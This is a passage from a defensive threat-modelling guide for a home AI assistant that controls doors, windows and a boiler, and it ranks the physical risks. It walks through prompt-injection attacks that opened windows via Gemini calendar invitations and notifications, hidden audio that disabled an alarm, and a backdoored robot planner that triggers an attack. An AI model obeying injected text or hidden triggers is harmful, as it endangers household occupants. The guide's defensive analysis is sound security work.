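| Screen changes before the tap | a task in the attacker's app and known button positions | another app opens during the task | have the operating system tie each tap to the intended app and button |
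| Counterfeit app | the agent identifies apps by icon or package name | a duplicate icon or an unfamiliar developer | check the app's signing certificate |
| Hijacked deep link | a malicious app registered for the same address | the wrong app opens | send the link only to the verified app |
| Fake login page or notice | accessibility access, and sometimes permission to draw over apps | an unexpected request, perhaps only on the virtual display | never give the agent passwords; check which app owns the window |
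| Broadcast of typed text | the agent types by open broadcast | none | send text only to a named, verified receiver |
| Model output run as a PC command | a PC controls the phone through a shell | unexpected files or programs on the PC | pass the text as data, without a shell |

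## Tracing the agent's actions to physical effects

An attacker can use a forged email or a malicious app to trigger a tool call, but the call's physical effect depends on equipment outside the phone. When the household assistant calls "unlock door", a motor in the front door should turn, but neither Android nor the model can detect whether it did.

### From a tool call to a moving part

The modeller works through the agent's tools in this order:

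1. List every action the agent can take. A tool with a range of values counts as at least two actions, because opening a window and closing it can hurt people in different ways.
2. Record each action's side effects, including those that come about through another person.
3. Follow each device command through the app, the cloud service and the hub to the actuator, the part that moves or heats something. Note what each component checks and what it reports back.
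4. Describe the physical result: whether anyone can reverse it, how fast it happens, who is exposed to it, and whether someone is likely to be there.
5. Find the worst state of the home in which it could happen.

Physical side effects that work through people are easy to miss. The "send message" action doesn't operate a lock, but a message from the user's phone can get her partner to let someone in. A grocery order brings a stranger to the house, and a wrong substitution could expose a guest to an allergen.

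The "unlock door" command goes from the assistant to the hub maker's cloud, which checks the account's token. The cloud passes the command to the hub, which sends it by radio to the lock, where a controller runs a motor that draws back the bolt. Each component checks at most whether the previous one had the right to send the command, and none has any information about the plumber. The reply that reaches the model may mean only that the cloud accepted the command, so the assistant could report an unlocked door while the bolt is jammed. If the hub was offline and the cloud saved the command for later, the door might unlock an hour after the plumber left. The modeller should ask the hub maker whether saved commands expire.

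The table gives the results for the household's devices, with illustrative times.

| Action | Physical result | Can anyone reverse it? | Who is exposed | Worst state to combine with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | bolt withdraws in seconds | the bolt yes, a burglary no | everyone in the home | an empty house, or a child alone in it |
| Lock the door | bolt extends in seconds | yes, by hand or with a key | anyone trying to get out or in | a fire, or a child outside in winter |
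| Open the windows | fully open within a minute | the windows yes, a theft or a fall no | family and guests | nobody home, or a small child upstairs |
| Close the windows | closed within a minute | the windows yes, an injury no | anyone with a hand in the gap | a boiler that leaks fumes |
| Switch the boiler on | heat and cost build up over hours | the boiler yes, the bill no | whoever pays | a family away for weeks |
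| Switch the boiler off or set it low | the house cools over hours | the heat yes, a burst pipe no | a baby, a frail guest, the neighbours below | a hard frost |
| Set the boiler high | taps run hotter within minutes | the water yes, a scald no | anyone at a tap | a child in the bath |

The assistant's actions can affect people who didn't choose it, including the user's partner, her child, the plumber and the neighbours, some of whom don't know it exists. The risk also depends on whether anyone is home, since an unlocked door is more dangerous when the house is empty, but hot water is more dangerous when someone is in the bathroom.

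The last column takes the most thought. If the door, the windows and the boiler each have two states, the home has eight. Three kinds of occupancy (nobody, an adult, a child alone) and two seasons bring the total to 48 combinations, which a modeller could check by hand. But each extra two-state device doubles the number, so in a home with many devices it is quicker to start from a harm, such as a scald, and work back to the combinations that allow it.

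Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful sequence. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reports an example from researchers at Binghamton University, in which a robot puts someone's medication in a cardboard box and, a few steps later, throws the box away. A language model may help find combinations that the modeller has missed. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses one to play the resident of a smart home. The model is given the time, the sensor readings and the state of each device, then asked which devices it would switch on or off and why.

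### The calendar attack on Gemini

In early 2025, text in a calendar invitation caused Google's Gemini assistant to open the windows of a real apartment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, including three that operated devices in the home.

Their attacker knows the victim's email address and can send her an invitation. He has no access to her phone, her network or the model, and needs no expertise in machine learning. The invitation must appear in her calendar, and whether it does depends on her settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers expect most people to keep the default. They add that the attacker may well be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a colleague or a former friend, whose invitation might get through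 even on the stricter settings.

Gemini consisted of an orchestrator, a model that plans each task, and component agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Google had separated the agents in two ways. Each one kept its working context private and returned only its output to the orchestrator, and only the orchestrator could start another agent. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker put his instructions in the title of an event.
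2. The victim asked Gemini what was on her calendar.
3. The orchestrator started the calendar agent, which fetched the events and returned them, titles included.
4. The attacker's title was now in the orchestrator's context. It contained an instruction to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use the home-control tool.
5. The victim read her events and thanked Gemini.
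6. The orchestrator started the Google Home agent, which operated the device.

The isolation did not stop the attack. The calendar agent was supposed to return event titles, so the attacker's text reached the orchestrator as part of a correct answer, and the orchestrator was allowed to start the home agent. The delay also helped the attacker. Brodt and colleagues explain that some assistants plan a task before they read outside text and are not allowed to change the plan afterward. An instruction triggered by the user's next message avoids this restriction because that message starts a new plan. Nassi and colleagues still list isolation among their recommended defences, which is reasonable only if it is combined with others.

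In separate demonstrations, the windows opened, the boiler switched on and the lights came on. The researchers used their own accounts and homes, and recorded videos. They did not attack a lock, although they name unlocking doors as something a burglar might want. The paper shows that the attack was possible on a product in public use, but gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

The researchers rate the window attack as a critical risk, mainly because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the people inside. They also class these device actions as easy to reverse, which is true of the devices themselves. But they acknowledge that someone who is away might not notice a running boiler for hours or days.

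Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It added confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, including device control, classifiers to detect injected instructions, and stricter handling of web links. Google says it tested these changes against the original prompts and many variations, and deployed them before the researchers published. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. According to the researchers, the protections Google described publicly in June 2025 were either ineffective or not yet in place during their study.

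### Later attacks on devices

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, tested the repaired assistant. Gemini refused the original kind of delayed instruction every time, but SafeBreach then used a message notification to open the windows again, by making the user's answer to a harmless question count as consent. SafeBreach reported this on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier blocked it. Classifiers are probabilistic, so the repair gives less assurance against the next variation than against this one.

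SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* points to people who use Gemini hands-free, for example while driving. A driver is away from home and not looking at her phone, which in the inventory's terms is close to the worst case for an open window.

In a test case from *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), the user asks for more air conditioning in the living room while hidden audio carries a second request. The agent calls the function that turns off the burglar alarm. If the home has an alarm, the modeller should consider the risk of it being turned off together with the open windows.

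The Binghamton researchers planted a backdoor in the model that planned a robot's movements, so that a trigger word at the end of a request changed the plan. When someone asked the robot to cut an apple and added the word, it attacked a fake hand with a plastic knife, as Popular Science reports. Compromising a model is much harder than sending a calendar invitation, but marking outside text as untrusted would not reveal this attack, because the hostile behaviour is already in the model.

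### Commands forged without the assistant

An attacker may not need to deceive a model. Robots and drones usually come with a companion app, which is the manufacturer's app for setting up and controlling the device. The app can often send commands either through the manufacturer's cloud or directly over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or the home network. The direct connection is faster and works without the internet, but the app and the device then have to establish trust without the cloud.

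Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications*, looked for mistakes in how these apps encrypt data and prove their identity. They searched Google Play and a research archive for candidate Android apps, then manually removed any that did not actively control or monitor a device. This left 507, covering drones, wearables, and robots for cleaning, services, education, industry and farming. The team unpacked each app, turned its code back into a readable form, filtered out most general-purpose libraries, and searched the rest for five kinds of mistake:

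- outdated encryption methods
- unsafe encryption settings
- predictable random numbers
- passwords or keys written into the code
- connections without encryption or without a check on who is at the other end

The search produced 12,975 findings, or about 26 per app, though a small group of apps produced a disproportionate share. Drone and educational-robot apps tended to have insecure connections, while apps for cleaning and service robots more often used outdated encryption. When the team checked 244 findings by hand, 197 were real mistakes, a precision of 80.74%. Precision was only 64.44% for wearables. All 244 findings came from code relevant to controlling devices, so precision may differ for the rest. Attackers also may not be able to exploit every real mistake.

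The team therefore examined three apps closely. One service robot's app included the private key that was supposed to prove a command came from a legitimate user, so anyone who downloaded the app could extract it. A robot arm's app sent movement commands without encryption, and someone on the same network could alter or replay them. For these two apps, the paper infers the physical danger from the code.

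The remaining case is a robot dog made by Unitree. During setup, the app sends the home's Wi-Fi password to the robot, encrypted with a key that is identical in every copy of the app. The researchers captured a setup session and recovered the password. An attacker could do the same from outside the house, but only within radio range and while the owner is setting up the robot. The attacker could then join the home network and send the robot forged commands to collapse or stand up. The paper's introduction says only that the flaw creates the conditions for forged commands, but the case study presents the attack as complete and includes a picture of the hijacked robot. Unitree confirmed the problem and told the researchers it was working on a fix.

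Li and colleagues assume that the manufacturers' clouds and the devices' internal hardware are secure. This keeps the study manageable, but their conclusion that companion apps have become the most fragile trust boundary is unsupported because they did not measure the others. In a real household, weaknesses in the cloud or the device would add to those in the app.

The household's hub also has a companion app, so the modeller should check whether the hub accepts commands over the home network and how it verifies them. If it accepts forged commands, an attacker could unlock the front door however cautious the agent's model is.

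### False readings that lead to valid commands

An attacker can also interfere with the information that devices send back to the agent. Suppose the family adds an outdoor thermometer, and on summer evenings the user asks the assistant to open the windows if it's cooler outside than in. A burglar can make the assistant open them by holding an ice pack against the thermometer. The assistant has understood the request, compared the two readings correctly and sent a permitted command. Like the forged confirmation from the plumbing company, this attack contains no instruction for a filter to catch.

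Attackers can produce a false reading by changing the conditions around the sensor, as the burglar does, or by forging the sensor's messages on the home network. They may also be able to disturb the sensor itself. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites research on using sound to corrupt the output of accelerometers, the motion sensors in phones and drones, and on feeding false positions to GPS receivers. A drone with a false position might fly into a wall even if its planned route is sensible.

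Cameras and microphones can pass instructions to an agent as well as false facts. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies this in a home kitchen, where several language-model agents coordinate a physical task. The researchers try to cause safety violations by injecting instructions through the agents' perception modules, which tell the agents about their surroundings.

For each device command, the modeller should therefore list the readings that could lead to it and who can influence them. Checking a reading against a second source often helps. If the thermometer reading drops 15 degrees in two minutes while the local weather service reports a warm evening, ordinary code can reject it. The two sources should be independent, because the ice pack could cool two thermometers on the same windowsill. A patient attacker could still get past this check by changing the reading slowly enough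 to look like normal evening cooling.

### Mistakes with no attacker

An assistant can cause much of the same harm by mistake. For example, a family's calendar lists a week at the lake, and on the first morning the user says, "Close up the house." The assistant locks the door, closes the windows and switches off the boiler. The user's elderly mother is staying behind, asleep upstairs, but nobody put that in the calendar, so the assistant leaves her in a cold house by following its instruction.

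Ambiguous parameters are another common source of trouble. If the boiler tool accepts a temperature without specifying whether it applies to the rooms or the hot water, an agent told to "set it to 20" could leave the family with lukewarm tap water. The tool's description should name the quantity and the unit, and separate tools for rooms and water would be even safer.

People in a household also want different things, and the assistant can harm one of them by following another's instruction, even when both are acting reasonably. For example, the user's partner opens the windows because he is painting the child's room. The user, at work, sees a low temperature and tells the assistant to warm the house. The assistant closes the windows, and the partner breathes the fumes.

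For most families, mistakes like these are probably more likely than an attack by a burglar who writes instructions for a language model. When the assistant switches off the boiler, the log looks much the same whether the cause was a hostile email or a bad guess. This is a good reason to choose safeguards according to the physical result as well as the attacker.

### Safeguards outside the model

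The position of a safeguard determines which routes it covers. If the boiler's temperature limit is in the assistant's code, someone who has taken over the family's hub account can still exceed it. If the limit is in the hub maker's cloud, an attacker on the home network may be able to bypass it by commanding the hub directly. A limit in the boiler's own controller covers all of these routes, so limits on physical behaviour should be as close to the actuator as possible.

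Most of the harm in the inventory, however, can happen at settings within a boiler's normal range. The lowest setting is dangerous for a baby in January, though fine in June, so the controller might need a higher minimum in winter. A fixed maximum can't be set low enough to prevent scalds, because stored water must be hot enough to keep bacteria from growing, and water at that temperature can scald a child. A mixing valve, which adds cold water before the tap, deals with this mechanically, provided someone maintains it.

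An interlock blocks an action until some condition is met. For example, the lock's controller might not extend the bolt until a sensor detects that the door is closed. Without this check, the bolt could slide out beside an open door and the lock would report that the house was secure. The interlock depends on its sensor, though, and if the sensor works by detecting a magnet in the door, another magnet can trigger it while the door is open.

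Rate limits restrict how often an action can happen. A minimum time between switching the boiler on and off protects it from rapid switching when the model's output keeps changing. A limit on unlocking the door gives much less protection, because a burglar needs it open only once. An attacker could also use up the daily limit and lock the family out.

A presence check could allow the assistant to unlock the door only when the user's phone is at home. That would keep the assistant from opening the door to a burglar while she is at work, but it would also stop her from letting in the plumber. The check also fails if she goes out without her phone, because the system will register an adult at home while the child is there alone.

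Safe defaults determine what a device does when nobody is controlling it. If the boiler loses contact with the hub, it can return to a heating schedule stored in its own controller. This protects the pipes during an internet outage, but not if an attacker has already changed the schedule. The lock can lock itself again a minute after every remote unlock, but this can shut out a user who steps outside for a parcel without her keys.

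Manual override lets a person take over with a key, a handle or a knob, but only if someone can reach it. The assistant can also undo the override. If someone turns the boiler down by hand, the assistant might detect the lower temperature and turn it back up. To prevent this, the controller can ignore remote commands for a few hours after a manual change.

Nassi and colleagues recommend a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, a notice after every action and a button to reverse it. They left the countdown out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it relies on the user to stop the attack. A reverse button is easy to add and worth having. It would close the windows again, but it wouldn't remove a burglar who had already entered.

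### The lock in a fire

The default is hardest to choose for the front door. When an electric lock loses power, it can either stay locked or unlock. Staying locked keeps burglars out during a power cut but may trap the family in a fire. Unlocking lets the family escape, but a burglar can then get in by cutting the power. Connecting the lock to the smoke alarm doesn't remove the conflict, because someone could open the door by blowing smoke through the letterbox.

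In a better design, a mechanical inside handle draws back the bolt without power, a network or the assistant, while the door stays locked from the outside. The assistant should have no command that disables the handle. The modeller should also check for any setting that disables it, such as a holiday mode that locks the door from both sides.

A small child may still be unable to turn the handle in a fire, or may turn it when there is no fire and walk into the street. Firefighters may have to force the door, which takes time. The mechanical handle is still the better choice for this family because an adult is normally at home with the child and can open the door for both of them. The residual risk is greatest when the child is alone or the adult can't reach the door, and the modeller should record both cases in the threat model's entry for the lock.

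## Scoring and ranking the risks

The household's inventory of physical effects lists both a heating bill and a scalded child but doesn't show which threats to deal with first, so the modeller has to rank them. Most methods combine an estimate of how bad an outcome would be with an estimate of how likely it is. Both estimates are rough for an agent, and the way a method combines them can change the ranking.

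### A method from the car industry

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a procedure from ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Nassi and colleagues adapted it for people who use assistants such as Gemini. They rate the impact and the likelihood of each threat, then look up the risk in a matrix.

They rate impact in four categories and keep the highest rating, so an attack that affects only privacy can still be critical.

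| Impact | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | no loss | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Minor | under $100 | easy to reverse | slight effect on the user's mental health | harmless data leaks |
| Moderate | under $1,000 | some effort to reverse | marked effect on mental health, or a negligible one on the home | the user's town or neighbourhood |
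| Severe | under $10,000 | significant effort to reverse | a change in the home that could lead to worse | important data, such as calendar events |
| Critical | over $10,000 | a lost capability, such as control of an account | danger to the user's life | emails, passwords or live video |

Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack.

| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
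|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | laptop or phone | one server with a graphics processor (GPU) | a cluster of GPUs | restricted tools, such as state-grade spyware |
| Expertise | layperson | computing graduate | AI specialist with a doctorate | a team of specialists |
| Window of opportunity | any time | certain hours each day | about once a month | about once a year |
| Knowledge | nothing, or public facts | the user's email address | the user's password | how the assistant works internally |
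| Preparation time | under a day | under a week | under a month | under a year |
| User interaction | none | a frequent request | an unusual request | extensive, such as typing in personal details |

The matrix gives the risk for each combination.

| Likelihood (mean score) | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3.0) | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
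| Likely (1.8 to under 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to under 1.8) | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to under 1.2) | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (under 0.6) | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

### Three calculations

To open the windows through a calendar invitation, the attacker needs a laptop (3), a graduate's skills (2) and the victim's email address (2). He can attack at any time (3), after less than a day's preparation (3), and the victim only has to ask about her calendar (2).

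(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5

The researchers rate this as "very likely" and its privacy impact as critical, so the risk is Critical. They rate the danger from burglars only as severe, which on its own would have made the risk Very High.

Switching on the boiler has the same likelihood. Its highest impact rating is moderate, for safety, so the risk is High.

In the phishing case, Gemini shows a link to a fake website to the user, who has to type in her details. User interaction therefore scores 0, and the mean falls to 13 / 6, or about 2.17, which rates as "likely". The privacy impact is critical, so the risk is Very High.

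### Before and after mitigation

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a High to Critical risk, but their list has four Critical, two Very High and four High threats out of 14, which is 71%. Both figures cover only the scenarios they chose, not all attacks on assistants. They rated 13 of the 14 threats "very likely", so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact.

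The researchers then rescored the threats on the assumption that Google had deployed five defences, including user confirmation and separation between agents. They judged that an attacker would need a GPU cluster (1), specialist skills (1), knowledge of how the defences work (0) and several months (0). The window of opportunity stays at 3 and user interaction at 2. The mean is 7 / 6, or about 1.17, which is "unlikely". Six threats drop to Medium, four to Low and four to Very Low.

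These scores are judgements about what an attacker would need, and other evidence suggests that an attacker may not need the cluster or the months of work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which people attacked defended models by typing into a box on a web page. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) reports that the attacker needed only careful wording to extract private calendar data. Google's defences are not the same as the five in the reassessment, so Miggo's attack doesn't directly refute the score. But if a specialist (1) could get past the defences in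 a few weeks (1), with a laptop (3) and an email address (2), the mean would be 12 / 6, or 2.0, and opening the windows would be a Very High risk.

How much a defence should lower a risk's score depends partly on whether the defence relies on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A filter for device commands may not do as well, because checking an answer for a secret is easier than deciding whether to allow a command to open a window.

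Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, propose two stricter rules for scoring physical attacks on car electronics. Under the first, analysts give a component no credit for resisting an attack until they have the required evidence, which for the most serious cases means test results. Under the second, they score the attack for someone copying a published method, because an attack that takes months to develop may take only days to copy. Both rules suit agents. If someone publishes a prompt that gets past all five defences, the next attacker again needs only a laptop and an email address, and the window risk rises from Medium back to Critical.

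### Small changes in the scores

Two careful people could easily differ by one point when scoring the window attack, and one point can change its risk rating. The attack scores 15 of 18 possible points, and "very likely" begins at 14.4. If the family rarely asks about the calendar, user interaction drops from 2 to 1, the mean becomes 2.33, and the risk falls to Very High. After mitigation, one extra point on any factor raises the mean from 1.17 to 1.33 and the risk from Medium to High.

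Averaging can also hide a requirement that hardly anyone can meet, if the other factors are easy. Suppose an attack needs no skill, preparation or user interaction, but the attacker must know the assistant's confidential internal design. Knowledge scores 0 and every other factor scores 3, so the mean is 2.5, the same as for the calendar attack.

Breier and Hou describe one of the car standard's example approaches, which adds up points for different kinds of difficulty but weights them unequally. A total of 13 or less means that an attack is highly feasible. Needing more than six months adds 19 points, which is enough to lower the rating to medium, but needing strictly confidential information adds only 11, which on its own would leave the attack rated highly feasible. It is safer to record the hardest requirement next to the score, with evidence that it is hard.

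Confirmation prompts raise a related problem. If the modeller treats a prompt only as extra user interaction, that factor falls from 2 to 0, the mean becomes 2.17, and opening the windows remains a Very High risk. Nassi and colleagues instead left user interaction at 2 and lowered four other factors, which gave Medium. Their calculation also covers four other defences, so the two results are not directly comparable, but neither describes a confirmation well. If ordinary code keeps the window closed until the user approves, the attacker has to get the user to approve, and a cluster of GPUs is of little use for that. Making any single factor as hard as possible lowers the mean by at most 0.5, so even a control that nobody could get past might hardly change the score.

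### People and measurements outside the formula

The safety scale covers only harm to the user. If a hostile email makes the assistant raise the boiler's temperature while the child is in the bath, the scale doesn't count the child's injury. The original standard rates harm to road users, a much wider group than car owners. A household can similarly replace "the user" with "anyone in or near the home". The impact of the boiler attack then rises from moderate to critical, and its risk from High to Critical.

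The formula's six factors also leave out the measured attack success rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, but only 66% with the largest budget. The test favoured the attacker, because a real fraudster can't see how the family's assistant responds to each email, although he may be able to practise on his own phone.

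The method's likelihood score mostly measures how easy an attack is, which the car standard more accurately calls "attack feasibility". An easy attack isn't necessarily a likely one, since a burglar who could easily carry out the calendar attack might still prefer to use a crowbar. The score also doesn't work for mistakes, because it considers the equipment, expertise and preparation required, and an assistant needs none of these to misunderstand "Close up the house".

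### STRIDE and DREAD

The STRIDE checklist helps a modeller find threats but does not score them. Its initials stand for six kinds of threat. For the front door, a modeller might list:

- a visitor who imitates the user's voice (spoofing)
- a false calendar entry for a plumber's visit (tampering)
- a history too sparse to show who unlocked the door (repudiation)
- a lock status that reveals an empty house (information disclosure)
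- repeated commands that shut the family out (denial of service)
- an email that gains the power to unlock the door (elevation of privilege)

STRIDE may add little after a thorough analysis of the agent itself. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied an automated STRIDE tool to a payments protocol for agents. All 124 threats the tool produced matched entries in a catalogue that the researchers had derived from MAESTRO, the seven-layer model for agents. The two analyses shared some definitions, which may have increased the agreement.

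DREAD supplies the scores that STRIDE lacks. It came from Microsoft and appeared in a 2003 book, according to *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026). A rater gives each threat a score from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds up the five scores.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to the protocol that connects agents to remote tools. It sorts 57 threats into STRIDE's categories, mostly tampering and information disclosure, and gives each a DREAD score. Scores up to 10 are Low, 11 to 24 Medium, 25 to 39 High, and 40 or more Critical. The table shows five of the threats.

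| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 (Critical) |
| Hostile instructions in a tool's description | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 (Critical) |
| Theft of login credentials | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 38.5 (High) |
| Excessive agency (unsafe decisions by an overly autonomous model) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 22.5 (Medium) |
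| Exposed configuration files | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 (Low) |

Some of these scores are hard to defend. Exposing the configuration files scores 0 for damage while stealing credentials scores 8, even though the files contain access keys and tokens. Excessive agency scores 0 for reproducibility, which means it is almost impossible to repeat, but the household assistant could switch off an elderly guest's heating every time the family goes away.

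The damage scale covers data and computer systems and has no level for an injured person. An attack on one person gets only 2.5 points on the scale for affected users, so its total score can't exceed 42.5.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective and say they used a published list of 25 vulnerabilities to guide it. Nassi and colleagues also assigned their own scores, so neither set is an independent measurement.

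A score for a whole protocol can also hide large differences between products. Huang and colleagues tested seven programs by giving each a tool description containing an instruction to read private files. The attack succeeded in one, partly succeeded in three and failed in three, although six of them used the same model. The modeller should therefore score the specific assistant the family has.

Experienced practitioners have criticised DREAD for years. The Shostack + Friends blog post *The DREAD Pirates* argues that raters rarely agree on middle scores, such as whether damage is a 6 or a 7, and that a fixed cut-off then gives this small difference too much weight. The discoverability score can also jump from 1 to 10 overnight when someone publishes a flaw. According to the blog, Microsoft repeatedly ended up with conflicting rankings for flaws found inside and outside the company, and switched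 to a "bug bar", a list of criteria that sets the severity of each type of flaw. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* says STRIDE replaced DREAD, but the blog's account is more plausible because STRIDE can't rank threats.

Newer formulas add factors for agents, but someone still has to choose the weights. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) starts with a DREAD-like score and multiplies it by 1.20 for attacks on the model's interpretation of text, 1.15 for attacks that chain tools and 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. If all three apply and compound, a score of 6.0 (Medium) becomes 9.1 (Critical).

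*SkillVetBench* (2026) scores whether an action can be undone and how far its harm spreads, both of which matter in a home. A language model assigns the scores, and the formula gives irreversibility less weight than spread. For a family, a scald that never fully heals on one child should count for more than a nuisance that affects many people.

### When to rank by the worst outcome

Multiplying likelihood by impact can rank a rare catastrophe below a frequent minor problem, so a builder who works down the list fixes the minor problem first. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) scores both factors from 1 to 5. A catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5, which is Low, while a minor problem with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 5 scores 10, which is Medium.

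Multiplying likelihood by loss works well when losses are recoverable and someone has measured how often they occur. If one grocery order in 50 arrives twice and the duplicate costs $40, the average loss is 80 cents an order. A family can weigh that against the trouble of approving each order.

Ranking by the worst outcome is better when an action could kill or permanently injure someone, because preventing duplicate orders, however many, doesn't make up for a death or such an injury. It is also better when the likelihood is mostly a guess or could change as soon as someone publishes a prompt, and it covers mistakes as well as attacks.

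A modeller who scores threats by their worst outcome can imagine almost any action leading to a death. The modeller should therefore consider only outcomes that could follow from a realistic state of the home. Many threats will still tie for the worst score, and the modeller can rank these by how often the home is in the dangerous state and how much time people would have to intervene.

### The household's ranked list

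This ranking applies to the first version of the assistant. The last column gives the risk from Nassi and colleagues' matrix, using a likelihood of 2.5 and counting only harm to the user. A burglary is assumed to cost more than $10,000 and a burst pipe somewhat less.

| Rank | Threat | Worst realistic outcome | Time to intervene | Risk from the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door unlocks for an outsider | an intruder attacks someone at home | seconds | Critical |
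| 2 | Windows open | a small child falls from upstairs | about a minute | Critical |
| 3 | Water becomes too hot | a child suffers life-threatening burns in the bath | minutes | High |
| 4 | Heating goes off in a hard frost | a baby or frail guest becomes dangerously cold | hours | Very High |
| 5 | Door locks at the wrong moment | someone can't escape a fire | minutes, but fires are rare | Medium |
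| 6 | Private mail or one-time codes reach an attacker | theft from the bank, lasting loss of privacy | none once the data has gone | Critical |
| 7 | Wrong or duplicate grocery order | a small loss of money | until delivery | Medium |
| 8 | False calendar entry | a missed appointment | until the appointment | Medium |

The grocery row's ranking holds only if nobody in the home has a serious food allergy. If someone does, a wrong substitution could kill them, so the row belongs in the top group.

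The fifth and sixth rows are the most debatable. A leak of private mail is far more likely than a fire behind a locked door, and the matrix ranks it much higher. The leak can also lead to the first threat, because stolen mail may show when the house is empty or the child is alone. The modeller should record that link so that nobody treats the leak as only a privacy problem.

The family also needn't address the threats in ranked order. Shostack + Friends recommend considering the cost of a fix as well as the severity of a flaw. The lock may already have an inside handle that always opens the door, in which case the family can deal with the fifth threat by checking one setting. Protecting the mail takes much longer because the assistant needs to read it for many of its tasks.

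## Choosing controls and where to place them

The first version of the household assistant runs every tool call the model returns, so one misleading email can cause it to open the front door. Its builders can add controls before outside text reaches the model, after the model responds but before a tool call runs, or in the operating system.

| Place | Household example | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
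| Before the model | mark the plumber's email as untrusted | may keep the model from being misled | the model can still obey marked text |
| Between output and execution | ask the user before "unlock door" runs | works whatever the model outputs | the code has the call but not the reason for it |
| Operating system | refuse to search mail while the phone is locked | the assistant cannot skip it | only Google or the manufacturer can add it |

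None of these covers a command that goes straight to the hub maker's cloud, so the lock and the boiler also need their own limits.

### Why Apple starts with deterministic controls

Apple advises developers to use deterministic controls as the baseline because their guarantees are easier to audit and reason about. Suppose the assistant's code blocks every "unlock door" call that the user has not approved. A reviewer can read that code and work out what it will do after any email. Testing a model trained to ignore instructions in emails shows only how it handled the test emails, and the next version of the model may behave differently. Apple still recommends adding probabilistic controls to the deterministic ones.

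A deterministic control can also fail if its rule is wrong or depends on a false reading, such as the temperature from a thermometer that a burglar has cooled with ice. A confirmation prompt is only partly deterministic. The code reliably keeps the door locked until the user answers, but the user may answer wrongly.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting means putting markers around outside text to tell the model to treat it as data. Apple demonstrates it in the Foundation Models framework, which developers use to build agents into their apps. The framework lets a developer's code edit the conversation history each time before sending it to the model. In the tea-party app, the code finds whatever the public feed returned, puts a marker at each end and leaves everything else unchanged. The same step can replace private data with a placeholder.

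These edits last for only one call to the model, so the code has to repeat them in every round of the agent loop. If the code marked a hostile post only when it first arrived, the model would receive it unmarked on the next call.

Apple classes spotlighting as probabilistic because an attacker can write text that cancels its effect, such as by imitating the closing marker so that the rest of the message appears to come from outside the marked area. Some models also follow the markers more reliably than others. Spotlighting takes little effort to add, so the household assistant should still use it for mail, calendar entries, the grocery app's screens and its own memory notes. It would not help against the forged confirmation from the plumbing company, because the model could correctly treat the confirmation as data and still treat its contents as true.

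### Checking every tool call

The same framework has a checkpoint called onToolCall, which runs after the model outputs a tool call and before the app executes it. If the developer's code raises an error there, the tool does not run and control returns to the agent loop. In Apple's example, the code asks the user to confirm before the agent orders tea. The framework guarantees that the checkpoint runs before every tool, so a developer can keep the whole policy in one place.

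The example policy is too permissive for a home. It checks only for calls to the tea-ordering tool and lets every other tool run. If a developer added a tool and forgot to update the policy, the new tool would run without confirmation. An assistant that controls a front door is safer if the policy blocks all tools by default and lists those that may run freely. "Create event" should not be on that list, because the model could put a blocked message in an invitation.

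Checking a tool call's parameters can catch some data poisoning. If the user says, "Tell my partner when the plumber is coming," ordinary code can look up the partner's number before the model reads any mail, then refuse to send the message to any other number. Such a check is much harder for "Reply to whoever wrote about the boiler," because the recipient has to come from the mailbox.

### When to ask the user

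Siri uses a more selective system for actions in other companies' apps. Apple's speakers describe it in this order:

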